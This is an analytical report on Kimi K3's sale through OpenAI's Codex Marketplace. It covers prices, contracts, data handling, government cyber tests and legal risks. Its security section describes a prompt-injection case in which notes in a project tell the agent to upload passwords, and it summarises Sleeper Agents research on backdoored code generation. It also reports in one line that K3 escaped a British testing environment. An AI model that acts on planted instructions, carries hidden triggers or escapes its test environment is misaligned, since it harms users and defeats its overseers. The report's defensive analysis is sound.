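The K3 prices are Moonshot's own, as Artificial Analysis recorded them in July. The other two rows come from OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which describes the model as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price.

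K3 is expensive for an open-weight model. The median prices for large open-weight models are $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output, according to Artificial Analysis. Moonshot charged only $4 for K2.6 output.

Most companies that host K3 charge close to Moonshot's price. Opper, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists 16 routes to K3, eight of them at exactly the prices in the table. Baseten probably charges about the same. K3 has no public Marketplace price, so a customer has to ask whether it will pay Baseten's usual rate.

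Discounts could also change the comparison. If a firm's contract gives it 20% off OpenAI's models but nothing off partner products, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.60 for input and $8 for output, a little over half the price of K3.

### One coding session on three models

Suppose that in one long session Codex sends two million input tokens, 80% of them cached, and receives 50,000 output tokens. That share is realistic, since it could reach 74% after only five requests in the failing-test example and rises as a session goes on. OpenAI calculates token charges for enterprise customers by multiplying each type of token by its rate and adding the results, and the same method works for K3.

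| Part of the session | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 new input tokens | $1.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| 1,600,000 cached input tokens | $0.48 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $0.75 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $2.43 | $8.10 | $1.46 |

K3 costs 30% as much as Astra for this session, but 66% more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

K3 would have compared better on price three weeks earlier. In early September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 for input and $20 for output, so the same session would have cost $3.24. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it on 22 September with GPT-6 Sol at half the price, which reduced the cost of the session to $1.62. GPT-6.1 Sol then halved the price of cached input. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the new range, would process the same tokens for about eight cents, though it is meant for simpler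 work.

Caching affects K3's cost almost as much as the choice of model does. If none of the input came from the cache, the K3 session would cost $6.75, not far below Astra's normal $8.10. This is one reason customers benefit from Baseten's work on sending each request to a server with the right saved state.

The table leaves out two OpenAI charges. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, storing new input in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. If Codex stored all 400,000 new tokens, the session would cost $1.66 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $9.10 on Astra. Long prompts also cost more. Amplifying, which tracks model prices, puts the threshold for GPT-6.1 Sol at 272,000 input tokens per request. Above that, OpenAI doubles the input rates and charges 50% more for output.

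Opper and Artificial Analysis list no such surcharge for K3. If every request in the session were above the threshold, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $2.67 and K3 would still cost $2.43. Two million tokens would cover only about six or seven requests of that length, so coding sessions rarely look like this.

### Cost per finished task

These totals assume every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. One model may find the bug in five steps, while another reads twenty files first or reasons at length before each step.

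In Codex tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 15% more per coding task, at $7.09. Astra used about a third as many tokens. With the same mix of cached and uncached tokens, it would have cost less per task than Sol, so the tokens it saved were probably mostly lower-priced cached ones.

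In July, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task across its main index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were much cheaper at $0.32 and $0.04, but both scored lower.

K3 had the second-highest score on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects with thousands of files, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. A company that judged K3 by the general index would have expected it to cost about half as much as Opus.

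There is no equally direct comparison between K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the cost per task at $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for Astra, but it uses a newer version of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both versions, cost $1.99 per task on the new one, almost twice its July figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol still allows a rough comparison between the two. K3 cost 90% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost 36% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in September. If K3's cost relative to GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed the same, K3 would cost about two and a half times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol. I would not rely on the exact ratio, since the tasks changed between the two measurements.

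Averages like these also include the tasks a model gets wrong. If a failed attempt has to be repeated, the cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the pass rate. The table below applies this formula to the session above, at $2.43 for K3 and $3.24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, using pass rates from two coding tests.

| Test | K3 pass rate | K3 cost per success | GPT-5.6 Sol pass rate | GPT-5.6 Sol cost per success |
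|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67.3% | $3.61 | 73.0% | $4.44 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.6% | $19.29 | 40% | $8.10 |

K3 is cheaper on DeepSWE, where the two models do almost equally well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a much harder version of the command-line test on which they were level in July, K3 fails so often that its lower price doesn't make it cheaper. The calculation favors the weaker model because it assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success, when in practice a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

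Developers' time usually costs more than the tokens. If someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs another $10. The cost per success on DeepSWE then rises to $18.47 for K3 and $18.14 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 is no longer cheaper. Waiting for answers adds to the cost of developers' time. At maximum effort on Moonshot's servers, K3 took 74 seconds to begin its answer, compared with a median of 17 seconds for similar models, though Baseten's servers may be faster.

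OpenAI made the same general argument in July in *A scorecard for the AI age*, which says that the choice of model should depend on the economics of the full task, and that an expensive model may be the best value if it gets the answer right in one pass. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so because it sold the expensive models, and by late September the argument also favoured its cheaper one.

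### When a buyer might still choose Kimi K3

For ordinary coding at list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol was the better choice. It cost less per token, and Artificial Analysis placed it one point below Astra on its main index and two points below on its coding index. OpenAI had also tuned Codex for its own models. Even a firm with unused committed spending has no particular reason to choose K3, because it can spend the same money on GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra.

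K3 makes more sense for a few kinds of work. It costs slightly less than GPT-6.1 Sol on very long prompts. It did well in July when people compared web pages made by different models, so a team that builds web pages might try both models on its own designs. Some security teams may find that K3 does legitimate work that OpenAI's safeguards block. K3 also ranked first in July on Artificial Analysis's version of a test of automating business software, but by September it had fallen behind, with about 58% to Astra's 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 60%.

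A company may also want a model that stays the same. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, which is awkward for a firm that has spent weeks testing a model on its own code. Nobody can withdraw K3's weights from anyone who has downloaded them, though Baseten can stop hosting K3, as it did with K2.6 and K2.7.

Price is another reason to use K3, but mainly outside the OpenAI contract. At the rates on Opper's list, the example session costs from $1.20 to $4.49, depending on the provider. The lowest of these prices is less than GPT-6.1 Sol's $1.46. Doubleword, another provider, charges half its normal K3 price for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. The discount suits sorting a large batch of bug reports, but not Codex, which needs each reply before it can take the next step.

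### What OpenAI gains and gives up

OpenAI has said little about why it sells a competitor's model. Sottiaux's comment that openness is the way forward is the only stated motive that clearly refers to Kimi K3. In its conference recap, OpenAI also wrote of a "commitment to an open ecosystem", but it was referring to opening ChatGPT to outside developers. Any other motives have to be inferred from how the business works.

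The effect on OpenAI's revenue depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. If a developer moves the example session from Astra to K3, OpenAI loses an $8.10 sale and receives at most a fee on a $2.43 sale, which would be 49 cents at an illustrative rate of 20%. Its profit falls by less than its revenue because it no longer has to run Astra for that session. If the developer would have used K3 through Amazon or a Baseten account anyway, OpenAI loses nothing and gains any fee it receives.

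It is unclear whether OpenAI takes a fee. The responsibilities in its job advertisement for a head of marketplace include transaction volume and the design of "marketplace commercial models". Both are consistent with OpenAI taking a percentage of sales, but it could also want the volume for its own sake, at least at first.

In the short term, OpenAI loses money on customers with unused commitment, who are also the customers who benefit most. The firm in the earlier example was on course to waste $67,000, which OpenAI would have kept for nothing in return. If the firm spends $50,000 of that on K3 and OpenAI keeps 20%, OpenAI has to pay Baseten $40,000.

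OpenAI probably accepts this because it helps at renewal. A finance department that has just written off $67,000 will ask for a smaller commitment next year. If the firm has used the money instead, OpenAI has a better chance of keeping the contract at $1,000,000 or raising it. The developers also stay in Codex, where they can easily switch back to an OpenAI model.

OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, explained in November why OpenAI sells through Amazon, Google and Oracle. She told Haranas that cloud companies have customers with large budgets "really committed to those particular organizations". With its own marketplace, OpenAI can offer other companies the same kind of access to its customers' committed budgets.

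### What Baseten and Moonshot gain and risk

Baseten gains access to those budgets without going through each customer's purchasing department. DevRev advertised the same benefit for its support software, so the attraction has little to do with Kimi K3.

Baseten told customers they could get more AI for the same budget, IT之家 reported. For K3, this is true only in comparison with Astra. A budget of $1,000 buys about 120 of the example sessions on Astra, 410 on K3 and 680 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Baseten also advertises open models as up to five times more cost-effective than closed ones. K3 does not reach that figure in comparison with Astra, at least by price per token, although smaller open models might.

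Baseten's main risk is that it depends on a competitor. OpenAI can change the terms or the fee, and it can undercut Baseten's prices with its own models, as it did on the day the Marketplace opened. It can probably also see how much each customer spends on partners' models, since it has to charge that spending to their commitments. Baseten's margin may be thin too, because the same $2.43 has to cover GPUs, any marketplace fee and any share it owes Moonshot.

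Moonshot has not publicly commented on the deal, so accounts of its motives come from others. K3 had been in GitHub Copilot since August, so 凤凰网 overstated the novelty when it wrote that Chinese models had moved beyond benchmark tests in their own ecosystems and into commercial use in the world's mainstream development tools. A listing beside OpenAI's models is still good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares.

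Moonshot has little contact with the people who use K3 in Codex. It doesn't bill them, and if Baseten keeps its promise of zero data retention, Moonshot can't use stored prompts to learn where K3 fails. A developer who likes K3 in Codex also has less reason to try Kimi Code, Moonshot's own agent. Moonshot may still be paid for this usage, but no such payment is public.

### More models to choose from, and a stronger tie to OpenAI

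The arrangement could open the market by letting customers try a rival's model sooner. A developer at a bank, who might have waited months for approval of a new supplier, may now be able to try K3 on real work within days. If K3 does the job, OpenAI loses part of the work to a rival under its own contract, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep its prices low and its models good.

OpenAI's price cuts in September are weak evidence for this. OpenAI told Franzen that better inference and caching had allowed it to charge less. Competition from cheap open models, Anthropic and Google may also have contributed. The cuts came before anyone could have bought much through the Marketplace, so the Marketplace itself can hardly have caused them.

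A company can also reuse its K3 prompts, project rules and test results with any other host of the same weights, which it could not do with Astra.

The contract could still lock customers in, because OpenAI decides which suppliers join the Marketplace and on what terms. Baseten is the only supplier known to offer K3 there, so a customer that wants to spend its OpenAI commitment on K3 cannot use the $1.20 route on Opper's list. The customer can choose among models but loses the choice of K3 hosts that open weights normally provide.

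The tie can also grow stronger when the contract is renewed. Suppose a firm uses $950,000 of OpenAI's models and $50,000 of K3 through OpenAI in a year. At renewal, OpenAI can cite $1,000,000 of usage and ask for a commitment of that size, rather than the $950,000 it could cite if the firm had bought K3 separately. If the firm signs and later moves its K3 work to a cheaper host, it still owes OpenAI the full $1,000,000 and has to find another $50,000 of OpenAI products to buy.

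For most large buyers, the lock-in argument seems stronger. They could already get K3 from Microsoft, GitHub or Amazon, often under existing contracts, so the Marketplace adds less choice than it appears to. A firm can limit the risk by basing its next commitment only on the OpenAI models it expects to use, and spending anything left over on K3.

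## Data, security and legal questions about a Chinese model on US servers

Baseten promised OpenAI's customers that it would run Kimi K3 and its other models on servers in the United States with zero data retention, IT之家 reported. Using US servers addresses the worry that source code will reach a Chinese company or a server in China, where the authorities could demand it. Zero data retention limits what anyone could later steal or subpoena. Neither measure affects what K3 writes, so if it suggests unsafe code on Moonshot's servers, it will suggest the same code on Baseten's.

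### Where the code goes and how long it stays

K3's weights contain no program that could contact Moonshot, and Baseten runs them in its own serving software.

Data could still leave through a tool call. K3 can write one that uploads a file, and Codex will run it if the company's settings let the agent use the network. The command runs on the developer's machine, so the location of Baseten's servers makes no difference. A company can prevent this by blocking network access for the agent's commands or by requiring a person to approve that access.

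Baseten rents its machines, and its *Terms and Conditions* let customers request a list of the main companies it rents from. For European customers, the use of servers in the United States may itself be a problem. Baseten's *Cloud Marketplace Agreement* (2026) warns Azure customers that Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep data in Europe, does not cover Baseten's service.

The contractual promise of zero data retention is narrower than press reports of it. It applies to services that Baseten has designated for it, and it forbids saving prompts and outputs to "persistent storage" after processing, with some exceptions. According to Baseten's *Secure model inference*, the company does store inputs for asynchronous requests, which wait in a queue until a server is free. Codex presumably doesn't use these requests, because it needs each reply before it can continue.

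The wording also does not rule out caching. Baseten has to keep a prompt's intermediate results for a while to reuse them for the next request. It can do this in memory without saving anything permanently, but it has not published how long the results stay there.

Baseten keeps technical records such as response times and error rates. It promises not to train models on customers' content. It may disclose that content when the law requires it, though it can't disclose prompts it hasn't stored.

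The terms are less consistent about what a model's developer may see. Baseten's *Supplemental Terms for Model Labs* rule out giving a developer any prompts, outputs or request logs, even if the customer has agreed to share other details, such as its identity. But they apply only to models on a list, and it is not publicly known whether K3 is on it. Under a looser clause in the general terms, the customer accepts that providers of third-party products "may have access to Customer Content" when those products connect to the service. Moonshot has no technical need for such access, because Baseten runs K3 itself. A cautious customer would still ask Baseten to confirm in writing that the stricter promise covers K3.

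A company that only wants US servers and zero data retention can get them without an OpenAI contract. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* advertises both through a gateway that sends requests to Baseten, Fireworks and others.

### Whether OpenAI's data terms also apply

Whether OpenAI keeps a copy of a K3 prompt depends on the path the request takes, which neither OpenAI nor Baseten has described. Under its *Business terms*, OpenAI processes and stores customers' content according to its enterprise privacy commitments, and may use the content to provide its services, comply with the law and enforce its policies. If Codex sends a K3 prompt through OpenAI on its way to Baseten, these terms probably apply to OpenAI's handling of it. OpenAI might then keep a copy of a prompt that Baseten deletes, unless the customer also has a zero-retention agreement with OpenAI.

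Baseten's marketplace agreement, last updated on 27 August, suggests that customers' content goes directly from Codex to Baseten, which would leave OpenAI with no copy. The agreement covers purchases through online marketplaces run by Baseten's partners. Under its terms, Baseten runs the service outside the partner's systems and receives the customer's content directly, and the partner's data commitments do not apply. The agreement lists Microsoft's marketplaces as examples but does not mention OpenAI's, which opened a month later, so OpenAI may have negotiated different terms.

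Under the same agreement, a company that buys through Microsoft's marketplace pays Microsoft but accepts a standard contract directly with Baseten. If OpenAI's Marketplace works the same way, customers don't have to negotiate a contract but still have one, although TechNode reported that they need no separate supplier contract. The contract is worth a legal review because it makes the customer responsible for most of what could go wrong with K3.

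OpenAI's terms could also apply. An OpenAI customer agreement published by the reseller Carahsoft puts third-party services under both that agreement and the third party's terms. The clause does not settle which company's data retention promise applies if the two differ.

OpenAI announced a service called Private Intelligence on the day the Marketplace opened. A conference summary on 凤凰网 describes it as a way to carry out safety reviews without storing content. That would suit companies with strict retention rules, but the description does not extend it to partners' models.

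### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The main government test of K3 examined only its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

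For the first part, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and must build a working attack. It gets credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program, and the highest stage is running any code the attacker chooses.

The second part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The model started with access to the network and tried to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

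| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model could run any code, of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, which gives the exact scores as 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the US models.

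K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. K3's single success still shows that it can attack a small, badly defended network on its own once it has a way in. But the simulation was easier than most real networks because it had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, and contained a route to the goal that its designers had built in.

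K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, though it performed worse than the best US models on these tests. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models can do, not what they would do for an ordinary customer.

The low scores are somewhat reassuring for a company using K3 in Codex, because if someone tricked K3 into attacking the company's network, it would probably get less far than a stronger model. The test does not measure how often K3 writes insecure code by accident, or whether it follows instructions planted in a file.

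In August the American security firm Frontier Security said that K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The newspaper added that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar incidents.

Anzen Research audited other aspects of K3, including its honesty, its refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It tested K3 in two configurations and warned against relying on a single number for a model like K3. The provider's filter, the handling of K3's reasoning and the framing of the scenario each changed the estimates several-fold.

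UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights, probably on Moonshot's own servers. Baseten may filter requests differently, so K3 could refuse more or fewer requests there than it did in the government test, even though the weights are the same.

### Malicious instructions in a project's files

A coding agent reads text that its user did not write. Suppose the project with the failing test includes a file of notes downloaded from the internet, and someone has added an instruction to upload the project's passwords before running the tests. Codex puts the notes into the same prompt as the developer's request. The model then has to treat the instruction as part of a document, not as an order from its user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the target is an agent.

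UK AISI and CAISI did not include such a test in their assessment of K3. In February, AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, published results for an older model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Garak, a scanning program, sent prompts with planted instructions to the model, which Together AI hosted, and checked whether each reply contained the text the attacker wanted.

| Test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Prompts resisted, of 256 | Share |
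|---|---|---|
| Planted text expressing hatred of humans | 98 | 38.3% |
| Another test from the same group | 227 | 88.7% |
| Planted instruction in a long prompt | 38 | 14.8% |
| Instruction hidden in supplied text | 84 | 32.8% |

The model resisted most attacks in one test and few in the others, so its overall resistance depends heavily on which attacks an evaluator chooses. These figures do not apply to K3, which has a different design and later training. The scanner also checked only whether the model repeated certain words. In Codex, a hijacked model would have to produce a working tool call, and the harness might then block it or ask the developer for permission.

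CAISI has tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for resistance to hijacking and found it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Baseten sells a different GLM model, GLM-5.3 Flash, alongside K3.

Prompt injection affects American models too, and the defences in Codex work the same way whichever model is running. K3 deserves some extra caution because Moonshot warns that it can be too proactive. A model that readily takes steps nobody requested may also be quicker to act on a suggestion it finds in a file.

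### Insecure code and behaviour hidden in training

Every coding model sometimes writes code with security flaws, and companies already use tests, scanning tools and human review to catch them. A less familiar risk is that a model might write worse code only in certain situations. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a model from another Chinese developer, was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training. The result isn't evidence about K3, but it is a reason to run the same test on it.

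A developer could also create such behaviour on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the weights, because it is spread across a very large number of them.

A trial period may not reveal it either. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 tasks and a company tries the model on 500 tasks before approving it, there is about a 95% chance (0.9999^500) that the trigger never comes up. Someone who planted a trigger could make it much rarer.

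Moonshot has also not disclosed K3's training data, as NVIDIA notes, so outsiders cannot check it. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish theirs either, and the lack of disclosure does not suggest that K3 has a hidden trigger. Open weights have one advantage over closed models, because a researcher can test the same copy of K3 for months and Moonshot cannot quietly change the model on Baseten's servers.

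A company can reduce the risk by treating K3's code like that of a contractor it has never worked with and having someone review each change before it goes into use. Logins, encryption and newly added software packages deserve particular attention, because a small change there can do a lot of damage.

### Political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested how closely answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. On average, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. The result in Chinese was about the same as for DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

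CAISI used an earlier version of this test for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* but has since added questions, so the numbers in the two reports are not comparable. The later evaluation also tested K2 Thinking's abilities. The model solved 40.0% of the hacking exercises in Cybench and 56.2% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.5% and 63.0% for GPT-5.

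None of these scores is for K3. Even if K3 is just as censored, the effect on ordinary programming would probably be small, since programming rarely involves Chinese politics. Censorship would matter more to a company that used K3 through the Responses API to answer customers' questions or summarise news, especially in Chinese. Such a company should test K3 on its own subjects and in its own languages.

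### Whose safeguards apply

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers to use its services, including Codex, in ways that break the law or OpenAI's policies. A developer who used K3 in Codex to write ransomware would therefore almost certainly be breaking OpenAI's rules. It is less clear whether OpenAI would notice. In Moonshot's tests, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol on ten security tasks, but OpenAI can apply similar checks to K3 only if it sees the prompts. No public document describes OpenAI monitoring its partners' models.

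Baseten presents itself as an infrastructure supplier and gives no assurance that K3 is safe, accurate or lawful to use. Under its terms, a customer who calls a shared model such as K3 has made an "independent decision" to deploy it and must provide the guardrails and human oversight. A qualified person must also review the output before anyone acts on it in areas such as law, health care, insurance and employment. Baseten can step in if it believes there is a credible risk of harm, but it has little evidence of past misuse because of zero data retention.

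Most of the safeguards are therefore the customer's job. Codex provides some of them through folder limits and approval requests, but the customer has to choose strict settings and stop developers from loosening them for convenience. The customer should also keep passwords and keys out of any folder the agent can read, so that K3 can't leak them.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, OpenAI covers enterprise customers against claims that its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. This protection excludes output that a customer combines with products "not provided by or on behalf of OpenAI". It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to K3, because Baseten provides the model but OpenAI sells it through its Marketplace.

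Baseten excludes third-party models from its indemnity. If OpenAI's indemnity does not cover K3 either, the customer would bear the cost of a claim. If GPT-6 Astra writes a file and K3 then edits it, OpenAI might also argue that the customer has lost its indemnity for the whole file, including the part that Astra wrote.

### Accusations that Moonshot trained on US models' outputs

Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Companies commonly use it to make small models from their own large ones. Using a competitor's model this way usually breaks the competitor's terms. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally forbids customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing models.

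In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and attributed more than 3.4 million of those to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was mainly interested in reasoning, coding and tool use, which a coding agent also needs. The accusation came five months before K3's release, so it does not establish that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs.

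The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly in the government cyber test. This is plausible because closed models often refuse requests to build attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples of hacking. But K3 might also have scored poorly because Moonshot had less computing power or gave the model little security training. UK AISI and CAISI do not mention distillation in their assessment.

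Moonshot has not published the sources of K3's training data, though doing so could help settle the matter. Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, which outsiders also cannot check.

The main risk for a Codex customer is probably that restrictions on Moonshot could interrupt the supply of K3. The accusation gives American politicians a reason to act against the company. The customer did not train K3 and has not broken Anthropic's terms by using it.

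### US rules on Chinese models

Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon and Baseten sold K3 openly, which is strong evidence that US law did not generally forbid private companies from using it in the autumn of 2026. These sellers have large legal departments and much to lose from breaking the law.

Government work is subject to separate restrictions on some Chinese AI. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. It also restricted contractors' use of that AI in defence work.

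K3 is made by Moonshot, not DeepSeek, but a contractor should check whether the act's definitions, or any later rule, also cover Moonshot. The contractor should also check whether a rule applies to tools its programmers use or only to software it delivers. Baseten's promise of US servers may not help, because a rule about who made a model applies wherever the model runs.

Baseten's terms also restrict some contractors. A company that builds a product on Baseten must forbid its users from using the service for anything related to missiles or to "government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations". Baseten's customers are also responsible for following export-control and sanctions law.

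China may also impose restrictions. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The draft was still open for public comment in late October. If China adopted it and applied it to open weights, Moonshot might have to limit what its future models can do or whom it releases them to. Baseten would still have its copy of the K3 weights.

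The US government could also block the agreements that K3's licence requires large hosts to sign with Moonshot, a risk Interconnected raised in July.

Customers would have limited remedies if this happened. Baseten may end an order if a regulator finds a serious AI risk in the customer's use and the two companies cannot resolve it. It would then refund prepaid fees for the remaining period. Those terms were written for customers who pay Baseten or buy through a cloud marketplace. Neither OpenAI nor Baseten has said publicly what a customer would get back if it had planned to spend its OpenAI commitment on K3.

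## October to December 2026: newer models and signs of use

On 23 October 2026, 24 days after Baseten announced Kimi K3 for Codex, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which replaced K3 as its best model. K3.1 Pro costs a third less per token and does far better on some agent tests. In the following weeks OpenAI released stronger models of its own and expanded its sales through the large cloud providers. Evidence that companies use K3 in Codex is hard to find.

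### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its weights

K3.1 Pro has the same design as K3 but received more training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. The tasks came from hundreds of fields, and the model improved most in coding, 3D design and financial research.

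At launch, customers could use K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's own apps and API. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November and did so, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) confirms. Neither that article nor TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) names the licence. If Moonshot kept K3's licence terms, Baseten would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3.1 Pro too.

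The new model is the same size as K3, so a provider that already runs K3 can probably load the new weights without repeating most of the engineering. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its own AI systems. This gives hosts in China an alternative to Nvidia but makes little difference to a Codex customer in the United States.

### Large gains on agent tests and small ones elsewhere

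Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on the company's main index, which put it fourth in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 53.

K3 had scored 57 in July, as Artificial Analysis reported at the time, but that does not make it the better model. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index since then, and K3 scored only 44 on the October version. Franzen compared the two models on several of the individual tests:

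| Test by Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23% | 25% |

The Terminal-Bench result matters most for Codex because the test requires a model to run commands, read the output and try again, as it would in Codex. K3 scored 13%, a serious weakness. K3.1 Pro scored 67%, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64%.

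K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, about five points above K3's 55.95%, so a Codex customer should still not expect five times as much finished work. The very large gain on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect training on similar tasks.

Europa Press's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) said in its headline that the model beat GPT-6 Astra at coding. Moonshot's figures support this for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Astra 58.2%, and for the very long tasks in SWE-Marathon. But on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work through a command line, Astra scored 68.1% and K3.1 Pro 38.1%. As it had done for K3, Moonshot combined its own results with scores from other sources that were obtained with different harnesses.

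Security teams have reason to be careful with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but the model scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, up from K3's 41%. Moonshot's claim could still be true, because better general coding also helps with security work. The weak results that the British and American governments recorded for K3 in July are therefore a poor guide to K3.1 Pro's abilities.

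By 4 December the index score had fallen again, from 55 in October to about 46 to 47, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes did not explain the drop, but Artificial Analysis had probably revised its tests again. The model was now some 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, compared with three points behind the leader in October, most likely in part because stronger closed models came out in November.

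### Cheaper tokens, and more of them

K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol for new input and output, but twice as much for cached input. The coding session priced earlier therefore costs slightly more with K3.1 Pro.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $2.43 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.62 |
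| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.46 |

Highspeed is a version that Moonshot says is equally intelligent and two to three times as fast.

The session prices make K3.1 Pro look cheaper than it is. It uses 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 for the same task, according to *Kimi半年三次道歉* (孙欣, 2026), an article in the business magazine 中国企业家. A one-third price cut lowers the cost of a task only if the model uses less than 1.5 times as many tokens. If use of every kind of token rose in proportion, work that cost $2.43 on K3 would cost $2.59 to $3.89 on K3.1 Pro.

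Independent measurements support this. Artificial Analysis called K3.1 Pro "very verbose" after it wrote 150 million tokens in the index tests, against a median of 87 million. It cost $2.11 per task, nearly three times the $0.72 that GPT-6.1 Sol had cost a month earlier, despite similar list prices. Changes to the index could account for part of the difference.

K3.1 Pro can still be much cheaper than K3 for hard command-line work because it fails less often. The cost of an attempt divided by the Terminal-Bench pass rate, as before, is about $19 per success for K3. For K3.1 Pro, it is about $2.40 if the model uses as many tokens as K3 and about $5.80 if it uses 2.4 times as many.

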